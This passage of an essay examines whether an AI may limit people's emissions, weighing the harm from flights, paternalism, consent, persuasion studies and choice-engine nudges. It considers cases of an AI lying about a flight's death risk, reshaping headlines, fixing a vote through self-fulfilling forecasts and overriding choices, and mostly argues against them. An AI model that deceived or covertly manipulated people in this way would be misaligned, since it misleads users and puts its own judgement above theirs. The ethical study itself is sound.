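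Conly does not want rule by experts. She argues that all human beings make errors of reasoning, so these errors give no group a claim to power over the rest, and an elected government should make the laws. But this argument holds only if every candidate for power makes these errors. Anyone who accepted her case for coercion would need another reason to oppose government by an AI that did not make them.

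Her case also concerns mistakes people make about their own interests. A family that flies to a beach every year, by contrast, enjoys the holiday while contributing to warming that harms other people.

### The argument from harm to others

In *Paternalistic Interventions*, Fernández Núñez (2025) imagines that Giuliana's action harms Gabriela, who does not have to put up with it. Giuliana may be rational, well informed and certain that the action is good for her. Under the harm principle, none of this counts against interfering, because the aim is to protect Gabriela rather than to benefit Giuliana.

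Most environmental damage harms other people, so the objections to paternalism do not protect it. Mill's point about self-knowledge is irrelevant to what a factory puts in a river. The owner also cannot say that the government is wrongly invoking his own good, because it is acting for the good of the people downstream. The economist Solomon Hsiang, quoted in Stanford University's *Past greenhouse gas emissions will cost global economy trillions* (2026), compares greenhouse gases to household rubbish. The law stops people from dumping rubbish wherever they like because it creates a cost for others. People normally pay someone to take their rubbish away, but they have never paid for their emissions.

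Harm to others is not enough to justify interference, however. Mill wrote that once conduct damages other people's interests, society has jurisdiction over it, and whether interfering would promote the general welfare "becomes open to discussion". Judging whether it would requires some idea of how large the harm is.

### One long flight

Burke, Zahid and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying climate loss and damage consistent with a social cost of carbon*, count a long-haul flight as the equivalent of two tonnes of carbon dioxide per passenger. Bressler (2021), in *The mortality cost of carbon*, estimated that every 4,434 extra tonnes emitted in 2020 would cause one excess death by 2100. On these figures, one passenger's flight would have about a 1 in 2,200 chance of causing a death by 2100.

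That estimate assumes warming of 4.1°C by 2100, well above the 2.8°C UNEP now projects under current policies. Bressler found that on a path to 2.4°C, it takes 9,318 tonnes to cause a death. A newer model in Bressler's *Breaking Down the Mortality and Social Cost of Carbon* (2025) counts deaths up to 2300. It gives one death per 7,309 tonnes if people become less vulnerable to heat as they grow richer, and one per 2,542 tonnes if they don't.

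Parncutt (2019), in *The Human Cost of Anthropogenic Global Warming*, made a much rougher calculation that includes deaths from hunger, disease and violence, and estimated one death per 1,000 tonnes of carbon. Burning a tonne of carbon produces about 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so this is one death per 3,667 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

| Estimate | Tonnes of CO2 per death | Chance that one flight causes a death |
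|---|---|---|
| Bressler 2021, 4.1°C by 2100 | 4,434 | 1 in 2,217 |
| Bressler 2021, 2.4°C by 2100 | 9,318 | 1 in 4,659 |
| Bressler 2025, vulnerability to heat falls | 7,309 | 1 in 3,655 |
| Bressler 2025, vulnerability stays the same | 2,542 | 1 in 1,271 |
| Parncutt, converted from carbon | 3,667 | 1 in 1,833 |

These central estimates are highly uncertain. At the low end of Bressler's 2021 range, the number of deaths is negative, because milder winters save more lives than hotter summers take. But as ProPublica points out, the metric counts only deaths from heat and cold, not those from floods, droughts, wars or disease. One chance in about 3,700 is a reasonable working figure. If each person who dies loses ten years of life, the flight takes about one day of life from strangers in total.

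Monetary estimates of the damage vary even more. Burke and colleagues put the future damage by 2100 from taking one long flight a year for a decade at $25,000 (range $6,000 to $77,000), or roughly $2,500 a flight. An earlier version of the work, *Quantifying Climate Change Loss and Damage*, put it at $5,500 for the decade. The estimate rose largely because the researchers added the delayed effects of hot years on economic growth. Climate Impact Lab's *Valuing the Global Mortality Consequences of Climate Change* put the cost of deaths alone, after adaptation, at $36.60 a tonne, which would be $73 for one such flight.

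Some of the spread comes from how the harm is valued, not from climate science. Bressler gets $237 a tonne, or $474 for the flight, using the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) method, which values a life in proportion to the average income of the country where the person dies. If a dollar counts for more when a poor person loses it, the same physical damage comes to $3,567 a tonne, or $7,134 for the flight. The difference is so large because 83% of the deaths occur in low- and lower-middle-income countries.

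### Small shares, scattered causes and absent victims

The harm from one traveller's two tonnes is no smaller because the world emits 58.4 billion tonnes a year. If a million people take the flight, they emit two million tonnes and cause about 270 deaths, which would be hard to explain if each person's share added nothing. Perhaps most of the flights make no difference and a few cause all the deaths, but nobody knows which, so each traveller still runs the same average risk of killing someone.

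Other people's emissions may even make each flight worse. In Bressler's 2021 model, deaths rise faster and faster as the world warms. A million tonnes emitted in 2020 causes 5 deaths in the five years when warming reaches 2°C, and 40 in the five years when it reaches 4°C. (For economic losses, Burke and colleagues found that the damage from one country's emissions hardly depends on what other countries do.)

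The reply that causation is too diffuse can draw on Mill. He thought society should tolerate "constructive" injury, where a person breaks no specific duty to the public and does no perceptible hurt to any "assignable individual" but himself. No court will identify a person killed by the emissions from a particular flight. But Mill was discussing people who make themselves less useful to society, such as by drinking, and he thought liberty did not protect conduct that poses a definite risk of damage to the public. Police, for example, stop drunk drivers before they hit anyone. Mill also thought society may make each person bear a share of the sacrifices needed to protect its members from injury. Once a country has divided a carbon limit fairly among its people, someone who exceeds her share breaks a specific duty, whether or not anyone can trace the damage.

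When many people's emissions contribute to a harm, it is hard to assign blame for the past. Researchers have to decide from what year emitters should have known better, and whether to charge the producer of the oil or the person who burns it. According to Nature Asia's *Economics* (2026), the researchers accept that calculating the damage does not settle what anyone owes. This difficulty is a better argument against punishing travellers for past flights than against limiting future ones.

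Many of the victims of emissions have not been born yet. In Bressler's newer model, half of the deaths come more than a century after the emission. Such a delay does not ordinarily excuse a harm. A builder who puts rotten beams in a school harms the children they fall on, even if he fitted the beams before those children were born.

Derek Parfit raised a subtler difficulty, the non-identity problem. Large policies change who meets whom, and therefore who is born. A girl born in 2090 in a hot world might never have existed in a cooler one, so if her life is worth living, it is hard to say that high emissions made her worse off. One answer is that heatstroke harms her even if she would not otherwise have existed. Philosophers still disagree, but the case against the flight does not depend on this problem, because the other half of the deaths come within a century and some of the victims are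 alive now.

The flight harms people whether or not animals and ecosystems count among Mill's "others". If they do count, the case for interference is stronger, and monetary estimates of the harm that leave out biodiversity loss are too low.

### How much interference the harm could justify

If a man fired a rifle over a city for fun, with one chance in 3,700 of killing somebody, the police would take the rifle away. But few people think the police should take away the passport of someone who flies once a year. People may judge the two cases differently partly because of a prejudice in favour of familiar harms. But travellers often have much better reasons than the man with the rifle, such as visiting a dying father on another continent, and there are ways to reduce flying without deciding whether each person's reasons are good enough.

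Suppose a holiday is worth $1,000 more to a woman than she pays for it. Stopping 3,655 holidays like hers would prevent one death, at a cost of about $3.7 million in lost enjoyment. Whether that is a good exchange depends on how much a life in a poor country counts. A charge on the ticket would let her decide whether to go, though someone else would set the amount. If the charge were $474, she would pay it and go, while someone whose holiday was worth only $200 more than its price would stay at home. If it were $7,134, neither would go on holiday, but she might still pay it to see her father.

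The harm from one flight can justify honest information about it, a charge that matches the damage, and penalties for people who evade the charge. If charges failed to reduce emissions, the harm could justify rationing. It is far from enough to justify an AI that intervenes in a person's mind to stop them from deciding to fly.

There are four tests that an interference should pass even when its purpose is to protect others:

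- Necessity. The harm must be likely without the interference, and the interference must actually reduce it. If a country already caps the total emissions of its airlines, grounding one passenger only frees a permit for somebody else.
- Least restrictive means. If two measures prevent the same harm, the one that leaves people freer should win. A highly capable AI would find this test harder to pass than a government does, because it has more alternatives. If it can design a cheap clean fuel, it has no business keeping people at home.
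- Proportionality. Even the mildest measure that works may cost more than the harm. One serving of beef a month adds 0.08 tonnes a year, a twenty-fifth of the flight, by the figures that Burke and colleagues use. An AI that enforced a limit on it would have to watch every meal.
- Fair sharing of burdens. By Bressler's 2021 figures, an average American emits 1,276 tonnes in a lifetime and an average Nigerian about 30, which is as much as fifteen long flights. A rule that took the same number of tonnes from each would be absurd. A flat charge has a similar fault, since the owner of a private jet would hardly notice it. According to Stanford University, one year's flights by a celebrity's jet can do over $1 million of damage by 2100, about as much as 400 long-haul flights.

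### Correcting humanity for its own sake

An AI that limited people's emissions for the good of humankind would mainly be stopping them from harming others. It might look paternalistic if we think of humanity as a single person, but most of the harm from anyone's emissions falls on other people. Stanford University reports that US emissions since 1990 have done more than $10 trillion of damage, nearly $3 trillion of it in the US itself. Even that $3 trillion is nearly all harm that some people did to others, because the US is hundreds of millions of people.

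The wood-burning street shows the difference between the two. If seventeen of the twenty families ask an AI to enforce a ban on stoves and three refuse, the AI does not treat the seventeen paternalistically, because they asked for the ban. It has a good reason to stop the other three, since each of their stoves saves its owner $300 but does $570 of harm to the nineteen other households. The three would also benefit from escaping everyone else's smoke, but they have turned that benefit down, and on Parry's account the AI may not count it.

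This suggests that a correction is paternalistic towards the people who refuse it if it cannot be justified without counting its benefits to them, even if all their neighbours welcome it. The stove ban is easily justified without those benefits. Forcing a family to insulate its loft might not be, because most of the gain is the family's own lower bills.

Fernández Núñez warns that calling people in general vulnerable, without identifying the particular flaw in a particular decision, can justify almost any amount of interference. A paternalist therefore has to show who is making which mistake. It is not enough to claim that the refusers are irrational, or that human beings in general are too flawed to run their own affairs, because the traveller and the wood burner may have no such flaw.

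### Actual, hypothetical and later consent

The government does not need a factory owner's consent to stop him from poisoning a river, but whether it is right to correct people for their own good can depend on whether they consent.

Actual consent is the clearest kind. A woman who wants to fly less might ask an AI in January to block airline websites for a year. If she begs it in June to unblock them, the AI has to decide which request to honour. It would help if they had agreed beforehand on how she could cancel, for instance with a week's notice. A vote is different because the people who voted against the measure have not consented to it. Whether a majority may bind them anyway is a question about political authority.

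Hypothetical consent is what a person would agree to if she were informed and thinking clearly. It is useful when nobody can ask her, as with Mill's man at the bridge, whom nobody has time to warn, but much less so when someone could ask and prefers not to. Begon uses Groll's example of a doctor who operates before a patient regains consciousness, for fear that the patient will refuse surgery. The doctor acts paternalistically even if the patient would have said yes. An AI that can talk to billions of people at once will seldom be unable to ask. If someone has already said no, the AI can tell her it predicts she would say yes after more thought, but that prediction does not count as her consent.

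The remaining possibility is that people approve of the interference afterwards. Parents who make a child practise the piano hope for this, and sometimes the child is later grateful. People can forgive an interference, but their later approval cannot have authorised it at the time. It may still be evidence that the interference did good, but only if they would not have approved of a bad one.

People's later approval of a programme is weaker evidence that it was good if the AI running it can change their minds. Suppose that a programme is equally likely to be good or bad, and that most people come to approve of 80% of good programmes and 20% of bad ones. If most people approve of this one, the chance that it is good rises from 50% to 80%. If the AI can instead get most people to approve of 99% of its good programmes and 97% of its bad ones, their approval raises that chance only from 50% to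 50.5%. John Rawls, whom Fernández Núñez quotes, gave a related warning that the prospect of later consent does not license attacks on a person's convictions and character.

People can have sound reasons for changing their minds about a policy, as when those who dreaded a smoking ban come to like it because the air in the pub is cleaner. One test is whether the same method would have won the same approval for a bad policy. Cleaner air could not have done so, but an AI could if it were sufficiently persuasive or altered people's preferences directly. It would help to write down in advance what would count as failure, and to try the programme in one region first so that people elsewhere, whom the AI has not influenced, can watch and decide whether they want it.

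## Changing behaviour by conversation and persuasion

An AI that only talks to people leaves them free not to change. If talking were enough to stop people damaging the planet, it would hardly matter whether it is right for an AI to compel them. Researchers have begun to test how much talking can achieve, though mostly with chatbots that are less capable than newer models.

The usual method is to ask what holds a person back, answer that reservation with relevant evidence, and propose something the person could feasibly do. Suppose the father in the draughty house thinks nothing one family does makes any difference. A leaflet about melting glaciers doesn't address that, but a chatbot can ask him why he thinks so, tell him how much of his household's emissions comes from heating, and suggest insulating the loft instead of buying a heat pump he can't afford.

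### Talking to sceptics

Czarnek and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues*, asked people for their main reservation about climate change. The most common were that it has natural causes (15%), that the problem is overwhelming (10%) and that climate policies would harm the economy (8%). One group then talked to a language model whose task was to address their reservations. A second group talked to it about an unrelated topic, and a third read about the scientific consensus.

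The conversations made people substantially less sure of their own reservation, while the consensus message did not. Both had small effects on general climate attitudes, but the conversations did more to increase willingness to make sacrifices and donations to a climate charity. The model mostly presented facts. It rarely appealed to people's values or to sources from their own political side, and people tended to change their minds less when it did. Roughly 35–40% of the effect remained after a month.

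Hornsey's group got weaker results in *The promise and limitations of using GenAI to reduce climate skepticism* (2025). In experiments with 949 and 333 people, sceptics who had short conversations with ChatGPT became slightly less sure of their views and slightly more inclined to act. Six rounds of conversation worked no better than three, and the drop in scepticism was gone two weeks later. The results may differ because Czarnek and colleagues measured a specific reservation, which a good answer can remove, whereas Hornsey's group measured general scepticism.

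An AI could repeat the conversation whenever its effect wore off, but if it had to do so every fortnight, the conversation would start to look more like advertising than argument.

Some people resist persuasion altogether. *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation* (Wardle, Brown and Scales, 2026) examines transcripts of a chatbot trying to talk people out of conspiracy theories. Those most invested in a theory often dismissed the chatbot as naive. One told the chatbot that it believed anything in writing. A wiser AI might not do much better with someone who thinks official sources lie, because much of its evidence would come from those sources.

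### From concern to intention

Many people accept climate science and still emit a great deal, sometimes because they don't know which changes matter most. In *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI*, Remshard, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,201 Americans who were alarmed about climate change and divided them into four groups. One group talked for about six minutes to a version of GPT-4.1 that had data on the effects of different actions and on each person's circumstances, so that it would not, for example, recommend heat pumps to tenants. Another group talked to ordinary GPT-4.1, a third searched the web, and the fourth did nothing.

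Afterwards, people rated how likely they were to take high-impact actions, on a scale from 1 to 5. The averages were 3.56 with the specialised chatbot, 3.43 with the ordinary one, 3.36 after a web search and 3.40 with no intervention. Only the difference between the specialised chatbot and the web search was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, and it was small, at about a fifth of a standard deviation (d = 0.22).

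Support for climate policies averaged about the same with the specialised chatbot (86 out of 100) as with no intervention (85), though people this worried had little room to become more supportive. Policy support matters because solving a collective action problem, like the one on the wood-burning street, depends more on votes than on individual sacrifices.

In *OceanChat* (2025), Pataranutaporn, Doudkin and Maes tried an emotional approach. They recruited 900 people and analysed responses from between 683 and 782 of them, depending on the measure. Participants read a scientific text about plastic and climate change, read a sea creature's life story, or talked to the creature, an animated beluga whale, jellyfish or seahorse whose replies came from a language model. Compared with the scientific text, the conversations raised people's intentions to cut down on plastic and led them to pick more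 sustainable products in a simulated shop. The story without the conversation had no significant effect on either. Again, support for climate policy did not change.

The same researchers found that chatbots that did not pose as animals had much less effect. For *From Synthetic to Human* (2025), Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes ran one experiment on three groups of 1,200: real people, language models imitating those people, and language models playing invented characters. The attitudes the language models expressed changed considerably, but the real people's barely did. An earlier version of the paper, *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, reports that scores on a green consumption questionnaire, rescaled to run from 0 to 100, rose by 1.7 points for real people, 13.9 for the imitations and 24.6 for the invented characters.

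An AI that planned a campaign by rehearsing it on simulated people would therefore have greatly overestimated the campaign's effect. The result also raises a difficulty for coherent extrapolated volition, which depends on predicting what people would think after hearing better arguments. Better models may predict this more accurately, but the simulated people here were consistently too easy to persuade.

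### From intention to behaviour

Nearly all of these results come from asking people questions, and people often fail to do what they say they will. *LLM-generated personalized nudges for improving pro-environmental behavior* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites as a warning a 2026 trial in which chatbots raised parents' intentions to vaccinate their children against HPV. The increase had disappeared after 45 days, and no group reported more vaccinations.

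Li and colleagues measured behaviour directly. They recorded the electricity and hot water use of 233 students in Beijing dormitories for four weeks, then sent the students weekly messages for five weeks. One group got a text report comparing their use with that of similar students. Another got the same report as an image. The third also got suggestions that a language model wrote for each student, based on their past consumption, circumstances and replies to earlier messages. Each suggestion included a situation in which to act on it and an estimate of the savings.

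Students who received the personalised messages cut their electricity use by 32.4%, compared with 14.1% for the text report and 16.0% for the image. The difference from the text report was 0.56 kilowatt-hours per room per day. All three groups saved less hot water than electricity, and a colder shower is a bigger sacrifice than switching off a lamp. Hot water use fell by 14.1% with the personalised messages, 4.3% with the text report and 11.5% with the image, but these differences could have been due to chance.

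This is much better evidence than a stated intention, but the students copied the meter readings themselves, and only 169 of them supplied enough usable data on electricity. They were paid volunteers at one university during one winter. Three months later they reported little backsliding, but by then nobody was collecting their readings.

Li and colleagues suspect that the personalised messages worked because they gave students a plan. An ordinary report shows a student that she uses more electricity than her neighbours but leaves her to work out what to do about it, whereas these messages suggested a specific action and an occasion for it. If so, the AI helped with weakness of will as well as ignorance. The model predicted the largest effects for students who were already greener and had more money to live on, so the messages may work less well for everyone else.

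The extra saving came to about 20 kilowatt-hours per room over the five weeks. If all of that electricity came from coal, at about a kilogram of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, the saving would be 20 kilograms, or a hundredth of the emissions from one passenger's long-haul flight. Over a year, it would be about a tenth. Running the model used at most 0.3 kilowatt-hours per student, so the scheme saved much more energy than it used. But it cost about $8 per student and saved only about $2 in bills. That cost should fall as models get cheaper. The harder problem is persuading people to give up things they care about more than leaving a light on.

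### What makes a model persuasive

A highly capable AI might be much more persuasive than these chatbots. The best evidence on what makes an AI persuasive comes from politics. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models argue with British adults about 707 political issues. The 76,977 participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

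GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than through a 200-word message. Giving the models personal information about the people they talked to increased persuasion by less than half a point on average. Tailoring an argument to someone probably depends more on answering what she has just said than on knowing about her beforehand.

Larger models were more persuasive, but how developers trained and instructed them mattered more. Post-training, which adjusts a model's behaviour after its main training on text, raised persuasiveness by up to 51%. One method was to train a second model to predict which of at least a dozen possible replies would shift the person's opinion most, and to send that reply. This made a model small enough to run on a laptop about as persuasive as an earlier version of GPT-4o. An environmental AI would therefore have competitors, since an oil company could afford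 the same technique.

Instructions to the model raised its persuasiveness by up to 27%. The most effective instruction was to concentrate on facts and evidence, which worked better than storytelling or appeals to moral values. Across the experiments, models that made more checkable claims were generally more persuasive. As in Czarnek's experiment, around 40% of the effect (36–42%) remained a month later.

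The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. Fact-checking rated 62% of one GPT-4o version's claims as accurate when it was instructed to use information, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model with everything tuned for persuasion would make 22.5 claims in a conversation, more than most people could check in nine minutes, and get 30% of them wrong. That is almost seven false claims, compared with about one in the average condition.

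The false claims do not seem to explain why the models were persuasive. When the researchers told a model to make things up, it made more false claims but did not change more minds. Another kind of training, on examples of successful conversations, made models more accurate without making them less persuasive. So a persuasive AI need not be inaccurate, but rewarding a model only for changing minds is likely to make it less accurate.

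### Persuasion and manipulation

Rational persuasion means giving someone reasons that the speaker believes to be true and relevant, and it succeeds because she weighs them and finds them good. Manipulation bypasses her judgement or corrupts it. A lie corrupts it, because she may reason well from the lie and still reach the wrong conclusion. Either can involve emotion. It is reasonable to feel sorry for a whale choking on plastic, and telling someone about the whale may help her see why plastic matters. But frightening her with a danger that the speaker knows to be remote is manipulation.

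Would it be acceptable to mislead people into living greener lives? Suppose a woman is thinking of flying abroad for a holiday. The AI knows that the flight has about one chance in 3,700 of causing a death, but it tells her the chance is one in a hundred, and she is so horrified that she stays at home.

There is a serious case for an AI lying to someone to persuade her not to fly. The lie protects other people, so objections to paternalism don't apply. It also leaves her free to fly, which a ban would not. A high enough charge on the ticket would keep her at home too, and she couldn't refuse it. If the government may impose that charge, then arguably an AI may tell a lie that she is free to ignore.

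One difference is that she knows about the charge. She can think it is too high, vote against it, or pay it because her father is dying. The lie might also keep her from his bedside, and she would never know that anyone had interfered. Nobody else could judge whether the interference was proportionate either, because it works only while the true figure stays hidden.

False beliefs also affect other decisions. If the woman thinks flying is 37 times as deadly as it is, she may give up one flight, feel that she has done her share, and never insulate her loft. An AI that told millions of people the same lie would probably be caught. People who already suspected that scientists exaggerate would then have a good example, and it would be harder for the AI to persuade anyone of true things.

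The good a lie does can excuse it only if the lie is necessary. Most people would lie to a man about to blow up a dam if nothing else would stop him. With someone choosing a holiday, there is time to argue honestly or to charge her for the damage. Hackenburg's experiments also give no reason to think that fabrication works better than evidence.

A model trained to persuade can mislead people without anyone intending it to. This doesn't excuse the people who deploy it if they know how often it is wrong. They are like a campaigner who hands out leaflets knowing that nearly a third of the statements in them are false, but not knowing which ones.

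Influence without false statements is harder to judge. Bago, Muller and Bonnefon (2025), in *Using generative AI to increase sceptics' engagement with climate science*, had a language model rewrite the headlines of climate articles so that sceptics would be less inclined to avoid them. "Aircraft turbulence is worsening with climate change. Studying birds could help" became "Birds may hold the key to predicting turbulent skies". The new headline is true, but it leaves out the mention of climate change that would have put a sceptic off.

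In a test with 2,000 Americans on an imitation social media site, sceptics' approval of the climate headlines rose by 11 percentage points. They also saved 7 points more of the articles to read later, but that increase was not statistically significant among sceptics alone. After reading one article, participants as a whole moved 0.8 to 2.7 points out of 100 towards the scientific consensus, whichever headline they had seen. Bago and colleagues found some evidence that the new headlines made sceptics more likely to regret their choice of article. They also acknowledge that people might see the method as manipulative.

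A useful test is whether the influence would still work if it were explained. A chatbot can explain that it is asking about someone's doubts in order to answer them, and the conversation can continue. But a note under the headline that read "we left out climate change because you would have skipped this" might well lose the reader. By that test the headline is slightly manipulative, though human editors do much the same every day, and the reader can stop as soon as she sees what the article is about. An AI that did this to everything she read for years would be far more worrying. It would be controlling what she thought about, which on Cholbi's ranking is the kind of interference she has most reason to resent.

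The test is harder to apply when nobody set out to persuade anyone. According to *Greener Than Humans?* (2026), language models tend to express greener attitudes than the average German does in surveys. A chatbot may therefore nudge someone planning a holiday towards taking the train, without that person knowing about its green leaning. The remedy is for the company behind the chatbot to disclose that leaning.

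It can also be difficult to tell why someone changed her mind. In Remshard's experiment, the specialised chatbot improved people's knowledge of which actions matter most, but this did not explain why their intentions to act rose. They may have responded to encouragement, or to learning that an action was easier than they had thought, and neither would be manipulative. Wardle and colleagues raise the more worrying possibility that some people give way because they assume the machine knows best, in which case they would have given way to a bad argument too.

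### Faith in an AI's predictions

People may defer to an AI even when it offers no argument. Naito and Shirado tested this in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), using a version of Newcomb's problem, a puzzle from decision theory. A participant sees two boxes, box A containing $1 and box B containing either $3 or nothing. She can take both boxes or only box B. Before she chooses, she learns that an AI has already predicted her choice, and that box B contains $3 only if the AI predicted she would take it alone. Her choice cannot change the contents of box B.

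In two experiments, participants could take box B alone or both boxes, and taking both always paid $1 more. Over 40% of those who believed an AI had predicted their choice gave up the guaranteed dollar, though no AI had made a prediction. In the larger experiment, 42–45% gave it up when they believed an AI had made the prediction, compared with 15% when a random process filled box B. Across both experiments, this belief multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39, and the change in behaviour cut earnings by between 10.7% and 42.9%, depending on the supposed prediction.

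Naito and Shirado do not call this irrational. Some decision theorists would take only box B if the predictor were good enough, because people who did so would usually find $3 in it. If the predictor is right with probability *p*, people who take only box B get 3*p* dollars on average, and people who take both get 1 + 3(1 − *p*). Taking only box B therefore yields more on average only if *p* is above two thirds. Participants put the AI's accuracy at about 62% on average, and those who left the dollar behind did not rate it significantly higher than those who took it. Some may have had more confidence in it, but at the average estimate, even this reasoning favours taking both boxes.

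The four studies had 1,305 participants in total. In one, people played five rounds against an AI that always predicted they would take both boxes, and 31% were still taking only one in the last round. In another, which used imagined situations such as a job interview, human experts' predictions had a somewhat larger effect than an AI's. People therefore tend to defer to human predictions too, but an AI could make predictions about everyone, all the time.

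The experiments involved small sums of money, so applying their results to environmental behaviour is conjecture. But suppose an AI tells a family that they will fly to the beach again next summer. They may stop considering the train, even though the forecast gives them no reason to fly.

Defenders of benevolent correction might want to use this effect for good. Suppose the wood-burning street is about to vote on a ban, and the AI finds that whatever result it announces will come true. A forecast that seventeen families will vote for the ban would be as accurate as a forecast of six, so a commitment to telling the truth does not determine which one the AI should give. If it announces seventeen, it has decided the vote while appearing only to report it. It could instead tell the families that the result depends on what they expect of one another, and leave them to talk to their neighbours.

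## Changing behaviour by arranging choices

An AI can change what people do without telling them anything. If it puts households on a green electricity tariff and lets them leave whenever they like, many will stay, whatever they think about climate change.

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein popularised the term "nudge" in 2008. By their definition, a nudge changes behaviour predictably, leaves every option open and the incentives much the same, and is easy and cheap to avoid. Putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria is a nudge, but banning junk food is not. The green tariff qualifies if a household can leave it with a click, but probably not if leaving takes an hour on the phone.

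Thaler and Sunstein defended nudges mainly as a way to help people live longer and healthier lives while leaving them free to do otherwise. Sunstein later separated paternalistic nudges, which protect the chooser, from "market failure" nudges, which deal with harm that the chooser does to others and include most green nudges.

### What AI adds

An ordinary nudge treats everyone alike, so it can fail to help the people it was meant for. In *Brave New World?* (2024), Sunstein points out that calorie labels seem to influence people with good self-control more than people who lack it. Home energy reports, which tell households how much energy they use, save people money on average. Some people would pay to receive them, but others would pay not to. A nudge can therefore improve average behaviour and still leave many people worse off.

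An AI could send the report only to households that would use it, and could keep adjusting its advice. In the Beijing dormitory experiment, the system that Li and colleagues built updated its summary of each student every week and chose suggestions partly from a library based on 3,219 public documents about saving energy and hot water. A researcher checked every personalised suggestion before it went out, which was feasible for 78 students but would not be for a billion people. The other difference is reach, since a software company can change a default for all its users overnight, while a cafeteria manager influences a few hundred lunches.

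Tailoring choices to individuals can also harm them. *Algorithmic Harm* (Sunstein and Bar-Gill, 2026) argues that personalisation is the main source of both the benefits and the harm that algorithms bring consumers, and that unsophisticated consumers are especially vulnerable. A system that can tell which households never check their energy tariff could move them to a green one or an overpriced one.

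### Sunstein's choice engine

A choice engine asks a person about her situation and preferences, then recommends a choice. Someone might ask for a laptop that costs less than $1,200, weighs less than three pounds and runs for eight hours. For cars, the engine might label three models Good, Better and Best, or name one as "Best For You". Sunstein's *Brave new world?* (2025), the published version of the paper, argues that such engines, authorised or required by law, could make people considerably better off while preserving their autonomy.

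Engines can be more or less paternalistic. One might only list suitable options. Another might make a bad option tedious to choose by adding extra clicks and questions such as "are you sure?", which stops being a nudge once the clicks become a real burden. A third might block the bad option entirely, which is an override.

Sunstein is most interested in mistakes that create internalities, which are costs that people impose on their future selves. Many people give too much weight to the present, so they may buy a cheap car that is expensive to run. Researchers disagree about how common this is among car buyers. Sunstein cites a study by Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues, who looked at what happened after misstated fuel economy figures were corrected. Buyers behaved as if a dollar of future fuel costs were worth only 16 to 39 cents off the price of the car. But other researchers have found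 that buyers respond strongly to petrol prices, and that telling them more about fuel costs does not change what they buy. A choice engine therefore cannot assume that someone who picks a car with high fuel consumption has made a mistake.

If the mistake is common, correcting it could do a lot for the climate as a side effect. When the US government assessed its fuel economy standards in 2012, it expected them to bring $633 billion in benefits. Drivers' savings on fuel made up $529 billion of this, and lower carbon dioxide emissions only $49 billion.

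An engine could also count externalities, the costs that a choice imposes on other people. It would multiply each car's emissions by the estimated damage per tonne and add the result to the car's cost. Sunstein suggests that it might do this by default or only when the user asks, or it might show two rankings, one with the damage included and one without.

*Liberal AI* (Sunstein, 2026) extends the defence to liberalism in general. Like Mill, the economist Friedrich Hayek defended free choice partly because individuals know things about their own lives that outsiders don't. Sunstein argues that an engine can make up for what a user doesn't know and still respect her freedom, because it personalises its advice and leaves the decision to her.

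Sunstein acknowledges that an engine might have too little information about its users, share human biases or add its own, or serve the interests of whoever built it. In 2024 he asked ChatGPT for a guide to manipulating people into buying an expensive car. It gave him ten techniques, such as showing customers a far more expensive car first and telling them that only a few are left. He thinks the law needs to protect people against such engines.

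### Two cars

Suppose a woman likes two cars equally. Car A costs €2,000 less than car B, but over the years she keeps it, it burns 2,000 litres more petrol. The extra petrol costs her €3,500, and the carbon dioxide from it does €2,000 of damage to other people. She counts only half of the extra fuel cost, or €1,750, so she buys A expecting to save €250 overall, but ends up €1,500 worse off than if she had bought B.

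An engine that points her to B helps her achieve her own goals by correcting her arithmetic. If she asked for its advice, giving it is not paternalistic at all.

If petrol were much cheaper, so that the same 2,000 litres cost €1,500, A would leave her €500 better off even if she took the full cost of fuel into account. The only reason to steer her towards B would then be the damage to others.

| Effect of choosing A over B | Petrol expensive | Petrol cheap |
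|---|---|---|
| Lower price of the car | +€2,000 | +€2,000 |
| Extra fuel | −€3,500 | −€1,500 |
| **Result for the buyer** | **−€1,500** | **+€500** |
| Carbon damage to others | −€2,000 | −€2,000 |
| **Result for everyone** | **−€3,500** | **−€1,500** |

Steering her towards B when petrol is cheap asks her to give up €500 to spare other people €2,000. The harm principle can support that, but a label that said B was "Best For You" would be a lie. The engine could honestly say that A is better for her and B is better once she counts the harm to others. (A carbon price equal to the damage would make B the cheaper car for her too.)

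The ranking also depends on the value placed on the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide, which she may never see. Burning 2,000 litres of petrol releases about 4.6 tonnes, so damage of €2,000 works out at roughly €435 a tonne. Sunstein uses $100 a tonne as an illustration. At €100, the damage would be €460, and A would be the better car by €40 even with carbon included. Bressler's figures for the same damage differed fifteenfold, depending on the weight given to losses to the poor. Whoever chooses the figure therefore makes a moral judgement for every buyer who trusts the label.

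While petrol is expensive, the woman cannot tell whether the engine is recommending options for her benefit or the climate's, because it would recommend B either way. In *Choice via AI*, Kops and Tsakas prove that an AI's recommendations can be perfectly consistent and still fit several different sets of preferences. Consistency therefore does not show that the preferences behind the recommendations are the user's.

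### How well green nudges work

The most striking success came from a default. In the late 1980s, an environmental initiative in the German town of Schönau proposed taking over the local power grid. The town voted in favour after a public debate, and the new supplier gave customers mostly renewable electricity unless they opted out. By 2006 almost every household in Schönau used green energy. But this was not an experiment, and many people in a town that voted for green power presumably wanted it anyway.

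Defaults work best for decisions that people make once or rarely. A household chooses its energy tariff every few years, but it decides what to eat several times a day, so a single default cannot cover all its meals.

The usual nudge for repeated behaviour is a report comparing a household's energy use with its neighbours'. The Beijing experiment cannot show how well such reports work by themselves, because every group received one. Hunt Allcott and Todd Rogers found that the effects of such reports shrank over time but did not disappear, and Paul Ferraro and colleagues could still detect the effect of a neighbour comparison two years later.

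Cordes and Henkel (2025), in *Enhanced “Green Nudging”*, treat this decay as a general weakness of green nudges. Using a model of how habits spread through a culture, they propose nudges that draw on role models and people's tendency to conform, to give people lasting green preferences. That might well work better, but it is a much bigger intervention than a reminder, because an AI that chose a person's role models would be changing what she wants rather than helping her do what she already wants.

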